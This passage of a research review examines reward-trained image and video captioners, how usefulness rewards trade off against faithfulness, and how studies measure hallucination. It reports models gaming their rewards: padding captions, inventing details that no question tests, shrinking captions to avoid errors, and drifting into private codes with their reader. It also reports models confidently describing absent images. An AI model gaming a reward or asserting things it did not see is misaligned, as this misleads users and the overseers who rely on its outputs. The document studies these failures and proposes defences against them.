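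They also reversed the method to train image generators. A language model writes questions and an answer key from the text prompt, and a vision-language model tries to answer the questions from the generated picture. One generator, FLUX.1-dev, improved its overall score from 59.9 to 71.8 on a test of how well pictures match their prompts. A text-only model can write the answer key because the prompt is already text, but the model answering the questions has to see the picture.

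The captions also tended to grow during training, because a longer caption answers more of the possible questions and the original reward did not penalise extra sentences. In the video experiments without a length limit, more than 30% of the captions became so long that the system cut them off. Xing and colleagues therefore added a bonus for shorter captions, which stays at its full value up to 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) and falls steadily to zero at 3,072. Captions then settled at a stable length and remained about as useful to the reader, which suggests that much of the extra text was redundant. Tang and colleagues list excessive length and severe hallucinations among the problems that reinforcement learning has caused in captioning.

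## Do descriptions trained to be useful also become more faithful?

In experiments so far, training a captioner to be useful has made its image descriptions much more complete but has hardly changed the share of their statements that are true. For video, that share seems to have fallen. A likely reason is that the reader's questions test only part of what a description states.

### Where usefulness rewards truth

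A false statement lowers the reward if a question depends on it, and CapRL's captioner cannot predict which facts the questions will cover. Correcting any false statement that a question might depend on therefore raises the captioner's expected reward.

Charts show this effect well because a reader can rarely guess the height of a bar from general knowledge, so the caption has to contain the right number. Xing and colleagues report some of their largest gains on charts. Their training raised the Prism score from 65.6 to 80.5 on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, and from 27.1 to 39.9 on a harder version. On general benchmarks, the score rose from 46.4 to 55.0 on MMStar and from 64.1 to 70.6 on SEED. Xing and colleagues conclude that the method produces more accurate descriptions.

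However, a reader's score can rise either because the captioner corrected a number it used to get wrong or because it added one it used to leave out. Only the correction makes an existing statement truer, and a Prism score does not distinguish between the two.

In their follow-up paper, Xing and colleagues also used measures that come closer to separating the two. On HAT, a benchmark for hallucination in captions, factuality roughly measures correctness and coverage roughly measures completeness:

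| Captioner | Factuality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the starting model | 79.3 | 59.3 |
| The same model after training | 80.5 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.8 | 69.7 |

Coverage rose by 14.4 points and factuality by 1.2. The trained model covered more than a much larger model, but a larger share of its statements were false.

The number of false statements may even have increased. For example, a caption with 30 claims, 79.3% of them true, would contain about 6 false ones, while a longer caption with 40 claims, 80.5% of them true, would contain about 8. The longer caption is more faithful by the usual measure, but someone who relies on every line has more errors to find.

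### False claims that no question tests

Suppose an image contains 20 facts, and the reader's questions cover 10 of them. Caption A makes 12 claims, all true. Caption B makes 24 claims, of which 16 are true and 8 are false, but none of the questions ask about the false ones.

| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Usefulness | 0.70 | 0.90 |
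| Completeness | 12/20 = 0.60 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Correctness | 12/12 = 1.00 | 16/24 = 0.67 |
| Equal mix of usefulness and correctness | 0.85 | 0.78 |

A usefulness reward prefers caption B, although a third of its claims are false. An equal mix of usefulness and correctness prefers caption A. If w is the weight on usefulness, the two captions earn the same reward when:

0.7w + 1.0(1 − w) = 0.9w + 0.67(1 − w)

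Using exactly 2/3 instead of 0.67 gives w = 0.625. The mixed reward is higher for A below that weight and higher for B above it.

Asking more questions would not necessarily help. If the questions covered all 20 facts, caption A would contain the answers to 12 and caption B the answers to 16, so B would still score higher. The question writer looks at the image and asks about what is there. If B's false claims describe a bicycle, a dog and other things that are not there, these questions will not expose them.

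The reward also encourages a captioner to write such claims. Suppose the captioner adds one more detail to caption A, and the detail has probability p of being true. The questions cover 3 of the 8 facts that A leaves out, and each of those 3 is worth 0.1. The detail therefore adds 3/8 × 0.1 × p = 0.0375p to the expected usefulness. It also lowers the expected correctness by (1 − p)/13, because a false detail would leave 12 true claims out of 13.

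The weights on usefulness and correctness determine how sure a captioner should be of a detail before including it. It should include the detail however unlikely it is to be true if only usefulness counts, and only if it is certain when only correctness counts. With equal weights, it should include details that are more than about 67% likely to be true.

### Measuring correctness during training

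Tang and colleagues looked for this problem in February 2026 by plotting reward and correctness over training. Correctness fell markedly in the later stages while reward kept rising. They suggest that the model learned to write captions that answered the questions but invented details the questions did not constrain, much like caption B.

They also compared the finished CapRL model with the model it started from. Vision-language models checked each claim in the captions against the images. The average score over nine sets of images was 67.77 for the starting model and 66.91 for the CapRL model, a 1.27% drop.

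Tang and colleagues call this a significant increase in hallucination, but the change is small and they give no margin of error. A model did the scoring, and a slight difference in how it scores could produce a gap this size. On the HAT benchmark, the same kind of training appeared to raise factuality by 1.2 points. Two small changes in opposite directions suggest that the training had little overall effect on the accuracy of image captions.

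The CapRL model scored lower on seven of the nine sets and higher on two. Its largest gain was on ChartQA (from 61.73 to 63.86), and its largest loss was on the perception benchmark MME (from 65.81 to 62.65). This is roughly what one would expect if training descriptions to be useful makes them more accurate about the details that questions cover. A chart contains mostly numbers and labels that a question could cover, while a photograph of a street contains many details that nobody asks about. But the score also fell on OCRBench, which consists largely of images with text, so the pattern is not consistent.

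The same model did better when a judge compared whole captions. Tang and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-32B, which could see the images, compare descriptions from the starting model and the CapRL model with those of three other models. The starting model scored −6.89 and the CapRL model 17.56, where a positive score means more wins than losses. This kind of comparison can favour extra detail even when a smaller share of the claims are true.

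The evidence of a decline is stronger for video. Xing and colleagues compared their video captions with reference descriptions, measuring recall (the share of the reference's content that the caption includes) and precision (the share of the caption's content that the reference supports).

| Benchmark | Recall before and after training | Precision before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 → 45.4 | 89.4 → 82.3 |
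| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 → 40.6 | 81.5 → 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 → 54.8 | 80.3 → 70.6 |

They offer two explanations for the fall in precision. Longer captions have more room for small errors and occasional hallucinations, and also contain true details that the references leave out. A scorer that works from a short reference would count those details against the caption.

The second explanation probably accounts for part of the drop. For Dream-1K, Xing and colleagues had Gemini-3-Flash write denser references and relaxed the matching for plausible details that the original references lacked. Precision fell least on this benchmark, but still by 7.1 points. Gemini-3-Flash had also written some of the training questions, so its references should, if anything, have favoured the trained model. Checking the unmatched claims against the videos would show how many were false.

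### Adding a reward for correctness

Tang and colleagues responded with CCCaption, which adds a second reward. The first works much like CapRL's. For the second, the method extracts up to five claims from the caption, and a judge scores each from 0 to 1 for how well the image supports it. Inventing a bicycle can now lower the captioner's reward.

This judge has to see the image, but it did not need to be stronger than the captioner. Tang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-2B as both the judge and the captioner they were training.

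The researchers trained the model with each reward alone and with both. In the table below, usefulness is the Prism score, and correctness is the share of claims that a sighted model accepts.

| Reward | ChartQA usefulness | ChartQA correctness | OCRBench usefulness | OCRBench correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.00 | 64.53 | 50.16 | 82.32 |
| Completeness only | 74.56 | 65.84 | 47.90 | 81.93 |
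| Correctness only | 71.60 | 68.11 | 40.45 | 83.55 |
| Both | 75.12 | 66.72 | 55.34 | 83.09 |

On charts, the completeness reward raised correctness by 1.3 points without a judge that could see the images. On OCRBench, which tests images with text, it slightly lowered both correctness and usefulness. The correctness reward alone produced higher correctness than the completeness reward on both benchmarks, but it lowered usefulness on OCRBench by almost 10 points. Only combining the two rewards improved both correctness and usefulness on both benchmarks.

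Across all nine sets of images, the full method raised correctness by 0.38 points, from 70.19 to 70.57. Tang and colleagues describe this gain as further suppressing hallucinations, though it is even smaller than the loss they found in CapRL. Usefulness rose much more, from 50.05 to 52.80.

Tang and colleagues gave correctness 95% of the weight and completeness 5% because hallucinations were sparse. In the example above, these weights would strongly favour caption A over caption B. They do not necessarily produce very cautious captions, however, because the training algorithm compares captions of the same image. If most of those captions contain few false claims, their correctness scores will be close together, and their completeness scores may still decide which one wins. A reward's influence therefore depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight.

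*MemLife* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a faithfulness reward matters most when the questions change. The researchers trained a model to turn recordings from wearable cameras into short written memories. A second model later searches these memories to answer questions such as where the wearer put a passport. Three rewards favoured memories that a search could find, that contained the facts needed for the answers, and that were faithful to the video.

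For this third reward, a frozen copy of the writer watches the video segment and rewrites the memory, changing only what the video does not support. Each word (strictly, each token) earns:

1 − (probability of the checker's preferred word − probability of the writer's word)

Suppose the writer calls some food "corn", and the checker gives "lentils" a probability of 0.8 and "corn" 0.1. The word "corn" then earns 1 − (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.3. If the checker also gives "corn" the highest probability, the word earns 1. In one published example, the untrained writer mistook lentils for corn, and the trained one named them correctly.

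The table shows how often the reader answered correctly from the memories. The training recordings came from the same collection as SuperMemory-VQA's test recordings, but from different people. EgoLifeQA has its own videos and questions.

| Rewards used to train the writer | SuperMemory-VQA | EgoLifeQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.50 | 52.80 |
| Findable and informative | 60.03 | 51.40 |
| Findable, informative and faithful | 60.35 | 56.60 |

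Training for faithfulness added only 0.3 points on the familiar kind of recording. On the unfamiliar kind, training without it left the writer slightly worse than no training, and adding it brought a gain of 5.2 points. A possible explanation is that a false detail not covered by any training question could easily mislead the reader when someone later asked about it. The scores measure the reader's answers rather than the share of true statements in the descriptions, so they support this explanation only indirectly.

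Xiong and colleagues multiply their three rewards instead of adding them, so a very informative memory gets a low reward if the checker rejects its wording. Multiplying usefulness by correctness also changes the result for the two captions above, giving 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.70 for caption A and 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.60 for caption B. In their experiments, multiplying scored 1.4 points higher than adding on SuperMemory-VQA and 0.6 points higher on EgoLifeQA.

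### Correctness through omission

A captioner can also raise its correctness by saying less, since a caption with a single safe statement can earn a perfect score.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) shows that this can happen even when a strong judge has access to the image. The study further trained a 32-billion-parameter captioner on 10,000 images. In the simplest version, Gemini 3 Pro received the image and gave each caption one overall score from 0 to 10, with or without a reference caption.

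The test used 160 images with human-written descriptions. Gemini compared each new caption with the human description, checked the differences against the image, and counted false claims and missing facts separately. Under the overall scores, false claims fell quickly but missing facts rose substantially. Captions also became much shorter, especially when the judge had no reference caption. Xing and colleagues had seen captions shrink to a single word under a small judge that could see the image, and the same pressure evidently exists with a far more capable judge.

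A separate benchmark of detailed captioning gave a similar result. After this training, the captioner's average score fell from 69.5 to 67.9 when the judge had a reference and to 65.8 when it did not. Without a reference, the score for the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1. Because these scores combine correctness and completeness, a captioner that stops mentioning numbers loses points even if it makes no mistakes.

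*ClaimDiff-RL* replaces the overall score with a list of differences. The judge compares the new caption with a reference caption from Gemini, notes every point on which they differ, and checks the image to decide which caption is wrong. Leaving out an important detail counts as an error too. One version of the reward compares the two captions:

reward = 1/2 − (errors in new caption − errors in reference) / (2 × number of differences)

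This formula applies when all errors count equally. If there are 10 differences, and the new caption has 3 errors and the reference has 5, the reward is 1/2 + 2/20 = 0.6. A second version ignores errors in the reference and gives 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

The method discourages captions that avoid errors by being vague. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward instead of a perfect one, because a vague caption might give the judge nothing to dispute. Captions also lose reward for repeated hedges such as "possibly" and "might be". With the comparative version, the average on the captioning benchmark rose to 71.5, and the score for the number of objects rose to 49.8.

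Some tension between correctness and completeness remained. The judge sorts errors into three levels of severity, and changing the weights on those levels moved the results along a trade-off:

| Weights, from minor to severe errors | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Between the first row and the last, the captioner made 0.86 fewer false claims and left out 0.43 more facts, so each extra omission came with about two fewer false claims. Someone checking a medicine label would probably accept that trade, while someone searching a large photo archive might prefer a fuller description with more false claims. Gemini wrote the reference captions, set the rewards and scored the test, so the numbers depend heavily on how reliable it is as a judge.

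### Checks that use no sighted judge

These correctness rewards all relied on a model that could see the image or the video. A developer whose judge reads only text would need another way to discourage unqueried inventions. Several methods look as though they might provide one, but the image enters each of them somewhere:

| Check | Where the image enters | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between independent descriptions | Other sighted models describe it | Errors that the models share |
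| Retrieval of similar images | It serves as a search query | Whatever makes this image unusual |
| Reconstruction from the caption | A program compares it with the new picture | Details that the generator or the comparison ignores |
| Questions about the caption's own claims | Somebody must use it to answer them | Errors made by whoever answers |

Agreement between models comes closest to a check that a text-only judge can carry out itself. Suppose a second model mentions any given true fact about the image 60% of the time and repeats any given false claim 5% of the time. It would confirm 60% of the claims in caption A, which are all true, but only (16 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.05)/24 = 42% of those in caption B, which has 16 true claims and 8 false ones. Rewarding confirmed claims would therefore favour A. If the second model were as likely to make B's false claims as its true ones, it would confirm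 60% of the claims in both captions, and the check could not distinguish them.

Some experiments support this approach. In the VCap experiments, a reward model that compared two descriptions without the image still produced almost the full improvement in factuality on one benchmark. A second description also helps a judge that can see. On the 160 test images, *ClaimDiff-RL*'s judge found 1.52 false claims per caption when it had both the image and the human description, and 0.97 when it had only the image. The description evidently helped the judge notice things to check. A text-only judge would get the same help but could not check those things against the image.

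Rewarding agreement between descriptions also favours obvious details. Two models will both mention a sign beside the road, but perhaps only one will mention a small crack in it. If a true detail loses reward whenever the other description omits it, the captioner will learn to leave such details out. A judge can avoid this by penalising only contradictions, but it will then miss an invented bicycle, because the other description won't mention a bicycle and so won't contradict it.

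*Re3Cap* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) checks a new caption by searching a large collection of captioned images twice. One search uses the original image to find the three most similar images, and the other uses the new caption to find the three most similar descriptions. From each set of results, the method keeps only sentences that closely match at least two others. Content that appears only in the caption's results suggests a hallucination, and content that appears only in the image's results suggests an omission. The captioner uses this guidance to rewrite its caption, and training teaches it to write the better version from the image alone.

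A text-only judge could not do this check, even though the comparison is between texts, because the first search requires the image and a model that can process it. Without that search, the check would show only whether the caption resembles descriptions of other scenes, which is another form of language prior.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on 500 images from COCO, a widely used photo collection. For one captioner, Qwen2-VL-7B, ordinary reinforcement learning with one of their rewards gave scores of 75.8 for objects, 58.2 for attributes and 38.7 for relations between objects. Adding the retrieval guidance raised these to 78.2, 59.3 and 44.2. The object and attribute scores combine correctness and completeness, and the relation score comes from answering questions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing false claims.

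The method assumes that similar images have similar contents. This is reasonable for a kitchen or a beach, but it could be harmful for the MMOTEL sign. The most similar photographs would probably show signs that read MOTEL, so their descriptions would count against the caption that correctly says MMOTEL. Jia and colleagues also warn that the method needs a large and varied collection, because a small one contains nothing relevant to many captions.

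Reconstruction instead uses a generator to draw a picture from the caption and a program to measure how closely it resembles the original. Jia and colleagues describe this as an established family of rewards for captioning. Its advantage over a fixed list of questions is that a bicycle invented in the caption would appear in the new picture and reduce the resemblance. However, the comparison requires the original image and can miss small differences. One extra letter on a sign changes very few pixels, and a generator might draw the usual spelling even if the caption gives the unusual one.

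Other rewards measure whether the caption can pick out the original image from a collection, or whether the images it retrieves resemble the original. These also use the image, but are weaker tests of whether the caption is true, because a caption with several distinctive true details might still retrieve the right photograph even if it mentions a bicycle that is not there.

The most direct way to fix the gap in a usefulness reward is to ask questions about the caption's own claims, but a text-only judge cannot answer them. It could put each question, such as "Is there a bicycle in this picture?", to a copy of the sighted model that has not read the caption. This would often catch a random invention, but it would miss a consistent misreading because the copy would make the same mistake. CCCaption does something close to this, since its judge is the captioner's own starting model. A developer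 who can run such a copy on the image already has a sighted judge, though a fallible one.

### Private codes between writer and reader

A usefulness reward can also fail because the writer and the reader change what words mean. Suppose training updates both, and they swap the meanings of "red" and "green". The writer calls a green car red, and the reader, asked for the colour, chooses green. Every answer is correct, so usefulness is perfect, but every statement about those two colours is false.

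Researchers call the gradual loss of ordinary meaning "language drift". The reward cannot prevent it, because it depends only on whether the reader recovers the right answer. If both models swap the meanings of the same words, the reward does not change. Words keep their ordinary meanings only if something else preserves them, such as a reader that does not change or a penalty for moving away from the original model.

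Drift can happen without a complete swap. For example, the writer might mention bicycles slightly more often when the road is wet. A reader that learns from the reward could start to take "bicycle" as a sign of wet roads. Mentioning a bicycle on wet days would then help the reader, so the writer would do it more often, whether or not the picture contained one, and each step would increase the reward for the next.

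CapRL keeps its reader model fixed, so it avoids the version of this problem in which the writer and reader adapt to each other. Training can still fit the captions to that reader's quirks, but it cannot change how the reader interprets "bicycle". Using one model as both writer and reader is riskier, because an update that changes how the model writes can also change how it reads. The self-reading methods described earlier carry this risk unless they keep the reading copy frozen.

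One can test for a private code, which only one reader understands, by giving the descriptions to a reader that took no part in the training. CapRL's captions pass a version of this test, since they were good training data for other vision-language models, and a private code would have been of little use for that.

The memory writer trained by Xiong and colleagues also passes, though with smaller gains. They kept the reader fixed during training, then replaced it with a larger model:

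| Reader | Gain on SuperMemory-VQA | Gain on EgoLifeQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, used in training | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, new | 0.97 | 0.60 |

The larger reader still gained from the trained memories, so they had not become a code that only the smaller reader could use. Xiong and colleagues relate the larger reader's smaller gains to having less room to improve, and it already did much better than the smaller reader with the untrained memories. But the writer may also have fitted its memories to the smaller reader's needs.

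Much of the writer's gain on SuperMemory-VQA also depended on the questions being phrased like those in its training. The training questions were in the first person, as in "Where did I put my passport?", and so were the memories. With the original reader and the same memories, the gain fell from 3.85 points to 0.32 when the questions referred to the wearer in the third person, and to 1.60 when they contained no personal reference.

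## How can a study show that perception improved?

A model that perceives a detail should change its answer when the detail changes. If two photographs differ only in the spelling of a sign, the model should answer MOTEL for one and MMOTEL for the other. Most studies instead report a single score before and after training, and that score can rise for reasons unrelated to perception.

### Answering without the image

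In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from visual questions in 20 categories and asked leading models the questions, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. With the kind of extra instructions evaluators often use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage. Its wording does not distinguish it from a description of a real image.

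Mirages can also earn high scores. On six benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. This ratio exaggerates the problem somewhat because it includes correct guesses. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that scores 50% with the images would keep half its accuracy by guessing at random without them.

Chance cannot explain another of their results. They trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Without the images, it must have learned from patterns in the questions and answer options. A model trained on the same questions with the X-rays could improve in the same way.

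How much a model can score without the image depends heavily on the benchmark. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, measured this for five models, and the table gives their average accuracy on some of the question sets:

| Questions about | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| Medical cases (MedXpertQA-MM) | 41% | 43% |
| Microscope images (MicroVQA) | 57% | 60% |
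| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 61% | 74% |
| Infographics (InfoVQA) | 34% | 88% |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 9% | 84% |
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 12% | 89% |

A five-point gain on the medical cases would therefore be weak evidence of better perception, but the same gain on scanned documents would be hard to achieve by guessing.

Ahmed and colleagues also explain why training may not teach a model to look. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer, and let H stand for entropy, the average uncertainty about the answer. The information that the image adds is:

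I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

They prove that this quantity equals the difference in training loss between the best model that uses the image and the best model that ignores it. Suppose that 95% of signs read MOTEL and 5% read MMOTEL, and that the photograph always shows which spelling is on the sign. The difference is then 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) = 0.29 bits per question. It would be 1 bit if the two spellings were equally common, because a model gains more from reading the sign when the answers are less predictable.

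One of their experiments shows that accuracy can be misleading. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ordinary examples, each with the right image and correct answer, and its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 56.2%. But when they gave it a blank or unrelated image, it answered as if the image supported the question 44.7% of the time before fine-tuning and 96.4% afterward. A study that reported only accuracy would have missed this change, though the change does not prove that the model had stopped using valid images.

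### Changing the question

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) tried to separate seeing from guessing by keeping the image fixed and changing the question. They took 540 images from existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each. Three drew on the original question or on simpler questions derived from it. Gemini wrote the fourth from the image alone, so the wording could not carry over clues from the original question.

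All eleven models that Singla and colleagues tested did worst on the fourth kind of question. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0%, and Phi-4 Multimodal's fell from 49.8% to 10.0%. When they then removed the images for six of the models, accuracy dropped to between 1% and 9%.

They conclude that models rely on textual clues, but their test without images weakens the evidence for this. The six models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. Text alone accounts for at most 9 points of their original scores, yet Qwen3.5-9B lost 27 points on the new questions and Phi-4 lost almost 40. Most of the fall must come from harder questions, or from clues that help only in combination with the image. The new questions were certainly harder to write well, since human reviewers corrected 42.8% of Gemini's answers to the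 fourth kind, compared with 12% to 22% for the others.

The wording of a no-image test also affects the score. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they let it assume an image was there. A test with a guessing prompt can therefore underestimate how much a model gets from text. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a benchmark for Polish, avoids this by removing the image and leaving the prompt unchanged. It also includes the reverse test, in which the model receives the image and the answer options but no question. A high score there would suggest that the options reveal the answer.

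### When the judge does not know what the model saw

A model can also produce a mirage when it does have an image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can observe this from the answer alone, so it compares the model's answers with and without the image as a proxy. In two open models, the paper could detect the behaviour from their internal activity, which a developer can inspect but a judge who reads only the answers cannot.

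Ahmed and colleagues measured how much a judge gains from knowing what the model was shown. They asked the model each question with the correct image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and an image of a different kind. Two judges looked for mirages in the responses to the last three. The text-only judge, GPT-4o-mini, read only the response. The informed judge, GPT-5.5, also received the question and a caption of at most twelve words for each image. Neither judge saw the images, but the informed judge had a description that did not come from the model under test.

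Many responses acknowledged that something was wrong with the image, and the text-only judge often called them mirages anyway:

| Image the model received | Responses that acknowledged a problem | Called mirages by the text-only judge |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 136 | 33 (24%) |
| Wrong image, same kind | 190 | 134 (71%) |
| Wrong image, different kind | 257 | 171 (67%) |

The informed judge decided which responses belonged in the middle column. The text-only judge had instructions to look for statements that no image was available, so it could miss a response such as "this is a kitchen, not an X-ray".

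The judges also differed on responses that accurately described the wrong image without mentioning that it was wrong. The text-only judge labeled 98 of 110 such responses as mirages when the wrong image was of the same kind as the correct one, and 39 of 44 when it was of a different kind. The informed judge gave the model credit for reporting what was there. A judge that isn't told what the image showed cannot distinguish these accurate descriptions from mirages.

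Ahmed and colleagues compared both judges' verdicts with human labels for 420 responses. Each judge found about 96% of the mirages, but only 48% of the responses flagged by the text-only judge were mirages, compared with 60% for the informed judge. For the model before training, the mirage rate was 74% according to the text-only judge, 45% according to the informed judge and 39% according to the human labels.

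The two judges were different models, but the improvement seems to come from the captions and the more specific instructions, not from GPT-5.5 being a better reader. When GPT-4o-mini did the informed judge's job, its agreement with people rose from 0.47 to 0.79 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

These errors can distort a before-and-after comparison. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when the image did not fit the question. Across 15 training runs, mirage rates fell from 45–88% to 3–18% as measured by the informed judge, and from 70–98% to 3–19% as measured by the text-only judge. The text-only judge made the improvement look larger because its rates were higher before training but similar afterwards. Training had taught the models to decline with a standard sentence, which probably made their refusals easier to recognise from text.

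Fewer mirages also did not always mean better perception. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate fell from 74% to 0.4% on blank images, but only from 38% to 24% on wrong images of the same kind. Noticing that an image is blank requires very little perception. The model also refused to answer on roughly 15% of valid images, up from 3%.

Altered images test perception more directly. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes models that give the correct answer to a classic visual illusion, then repeat it after researchers invert the features that create the illusion. People see the change at once. A score on the original images alone would count the models' correct answers as successful perception.

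### Tests that repeat the reward

A captioner can also score higher on a test because the test resembles its training. Prism is a weak test of the captioner from Xing and colleagues because its scoring and reader closely match those used in training.

The Prism questions came from other benchmarks, and Xing and colleagues found that training only on documents and charts also raised scores on general images. The captioner had therefore learned something that applied beyond its training images. But it could have learned to write more thoroughly for a text-only reader rather than to perceive better.

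CaptionQA, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, uses a much larger reader, Qwen2.5-72B, and has its own 33,027 questions about 657 images. This makes it a better check for adaptation to a particular reader, but it still measures usefulness. Yang and colleagues say that a correct guess counts. If the reader fills a gap in the caption from general knowledge, they treat the caption and the reader as one system and judge only whether that system succeeded. They reason that people who deploy such systems care about the final decision, however it was reached.

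This is sensible for choosing a captioner for a shopping site, where it is fine for the reader to correctly infer "leather" from "brown hiking boots". But a correct inference doesn't show whether the captioner saw the leather. The scoring does discourage wild guesses. On a question with four options, "cannot answer" scores 1/4 + 0.05 = 0.30 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the reader has a better than 30% chance of being right, which a reader with good background knowledge often will.

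Yang and colleagues limit such guessing in two ways. They gave Qwen2.5-72B each question ten times without the image, with the options in a different order each time, and discarded questions that it answered correctly more often than it would by chance. They also tested the reader without a caption, and it chose "cannot answer" about 93% of the time. Neither check rules out guesses based on a partial caption, as in the boots example.

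CaptionQA also shows how much perception and reporting can differ. When models answered its questions directly from the images, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the small open model LLaVA-OneVision-7B were only 1.1 points apart. When the reader answered from their captions, the gap was 17.2 points. The smaller model could evidently answer many questions about details that it left out of its captions. A captioner could therefore gain many points by mentioning more of what it already sees. To test whether perception improved, a study should also ask the captioner about the image directly, before and after training.

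GPT-5's direct score, close to 98% with the images, may be inflated because GPT-5 was one of the three models that wrote the questions and one of the two that checked them. A question entered the benchmark without human review if both checkers chose the original answer. If GPT-5 and the other checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both misread an image, the error could enter the answer key and raise GPT-5's score.

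### Longer descriptions

Yang and colleagues asked each model for captions with four different instructions. The resulting captions averaged 22, 356, 510 and 650 words. (The main text of their paper gives slightly lower averages for the middle two.) The longest came from an instruction that listed every category the questions might cover. These are some of the CaptionQA scores:

| Model | Very short | Detailed | Very long | List of categories |
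|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 79.0 | 81.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.9 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 74.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 54.3 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 65.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 47.1 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 62.9 |

Each row shows a single model with the same images, so its perception did not change. Asking for a detailed caption instead of a very short one still added 19 to 28 points, more than most training methods add. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect as this change of instruction if it teaches a captioner to write more.

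Extra length eventually stops raising the score. Going from 356 to 510 words added only 0.35 points on average, and the longest captions scored worse. Yang and colleagues found that models often responded to the list of categories by naming each one but saying little about it. Researchers therefore cannot correct for length by subtracting a fixed number of points per word. They should ask the trained and untrained models for captions of the same length, preferably at several lengths.

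### Reasoning that comes from elsewhere

A judge that reasons well, like the one in the debates run by Adhikari and Lapata, can raise accuracy without any model perceiving the image better. A study can control for this by keeping the judge the same and changing only the descriptions. If the judge does better with the trained model's descriptions than with the untrained model's, its reasoning ability cannot fully explain the improvement.

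Training can also improve the sighted model's reasoning. Singla and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B by rewarding correct, properly formatted answers, and its accuracy on the four kinds of question rose by 17 to 27 points. On questions from new sources, accuracy rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%, depending on the training set. They interpret this as a sign that the model relies less on textual clues.

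However, Singla and colleagues froze the part of the model that processes the image and trained only its language layers. The model may have learned to use the same visual information better, to reason more carefully, or to finish its answers in the required format. They acknowledge that formatting may explain some of the gain on their own questions. Their no-image test covered six other models, so it does not show whether this model also became better at guessing.

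Another of their experiments shows how text can replace some perception. When they gave models simpler questions about the image, with their answers, accuracy rose by about 18 points on two of the four kinds of question. The answers gave the models some of the information they would otherwise have had to find in the image. A description from a better model can help a judge or a student in the same way.

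### Three ways to count hallucinations

Studies that report fewer hallucinations may be measuring different things. Suppose a photograph shows a red car and a sign that reads MMOTEL, and a model writes, "A sign reading MOTEL, a red car and a bicycle."

CHAIR, an older measure, compares the objects named in a caption with a list of objects known to be in the image. The caption names a sign, a car and a bicycle, but the image has no bicycle, so the hallucination rate is one in three. The misspelling does not affect the rate. If the list of recognised objects did not include signs, the sign would not be counted and the rate would be one in two.

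POPE tests a model with yes/no questions such as "Is there a bicycle in the image?", about objects that are present and objects that are not. It does not check the model's captions, so a model could invent a bicycle in a caption and still be marked correct for answering "no" to that question.

A claim-by-claim check divides the caption into statements and compares each with the image. This caption makes five claims: there is a sign, it reads MOTEL, there is a car, the car is red, and there is a bicycle. Two of the five are false. But if the checker treats "a sign reading MOTEL" and "a red car" as one claim each, two of three are false, so the score depends on how the checker divides the text.

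| Change to the model | CHAIR | POPE | Claim by claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 3 objects absent | Depends on its answers | 2 of 5 claims false |
| It stops mentioning the bicycle | 0 of 2 | May not change | 1 of 4 |
| It reads the sign correctly | 1 of 3 | May not change | 1 of 5 |

Only the last row involves better reading, and only the claim-by-claim check registers it.

Questions written in advance can test for some of the details that a captioner invents. In CaptionQA's set of everyday photographs, 17% of the questions concern hallucination, including whether a caption mentions expected objects that are absent. But the question writers have to predict what a captioner will invent.

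### Withholding the image on purpose

All the experiments with text-only judges relied on someone who could see the images to score the results. This resembles sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. In sandwiching, a model knows more about a task than one group of people and less than another. The less knowledgeable group tries to get good answers from the model without help from the experts, who then assess how well the group did.

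Bowman and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2022. People without specialist knowledge used an unreliable chatbot to help them answer difficult exam questions and questions about stories they had too little time to read. They did better than the chatbot did alone, and better than they had done without it.

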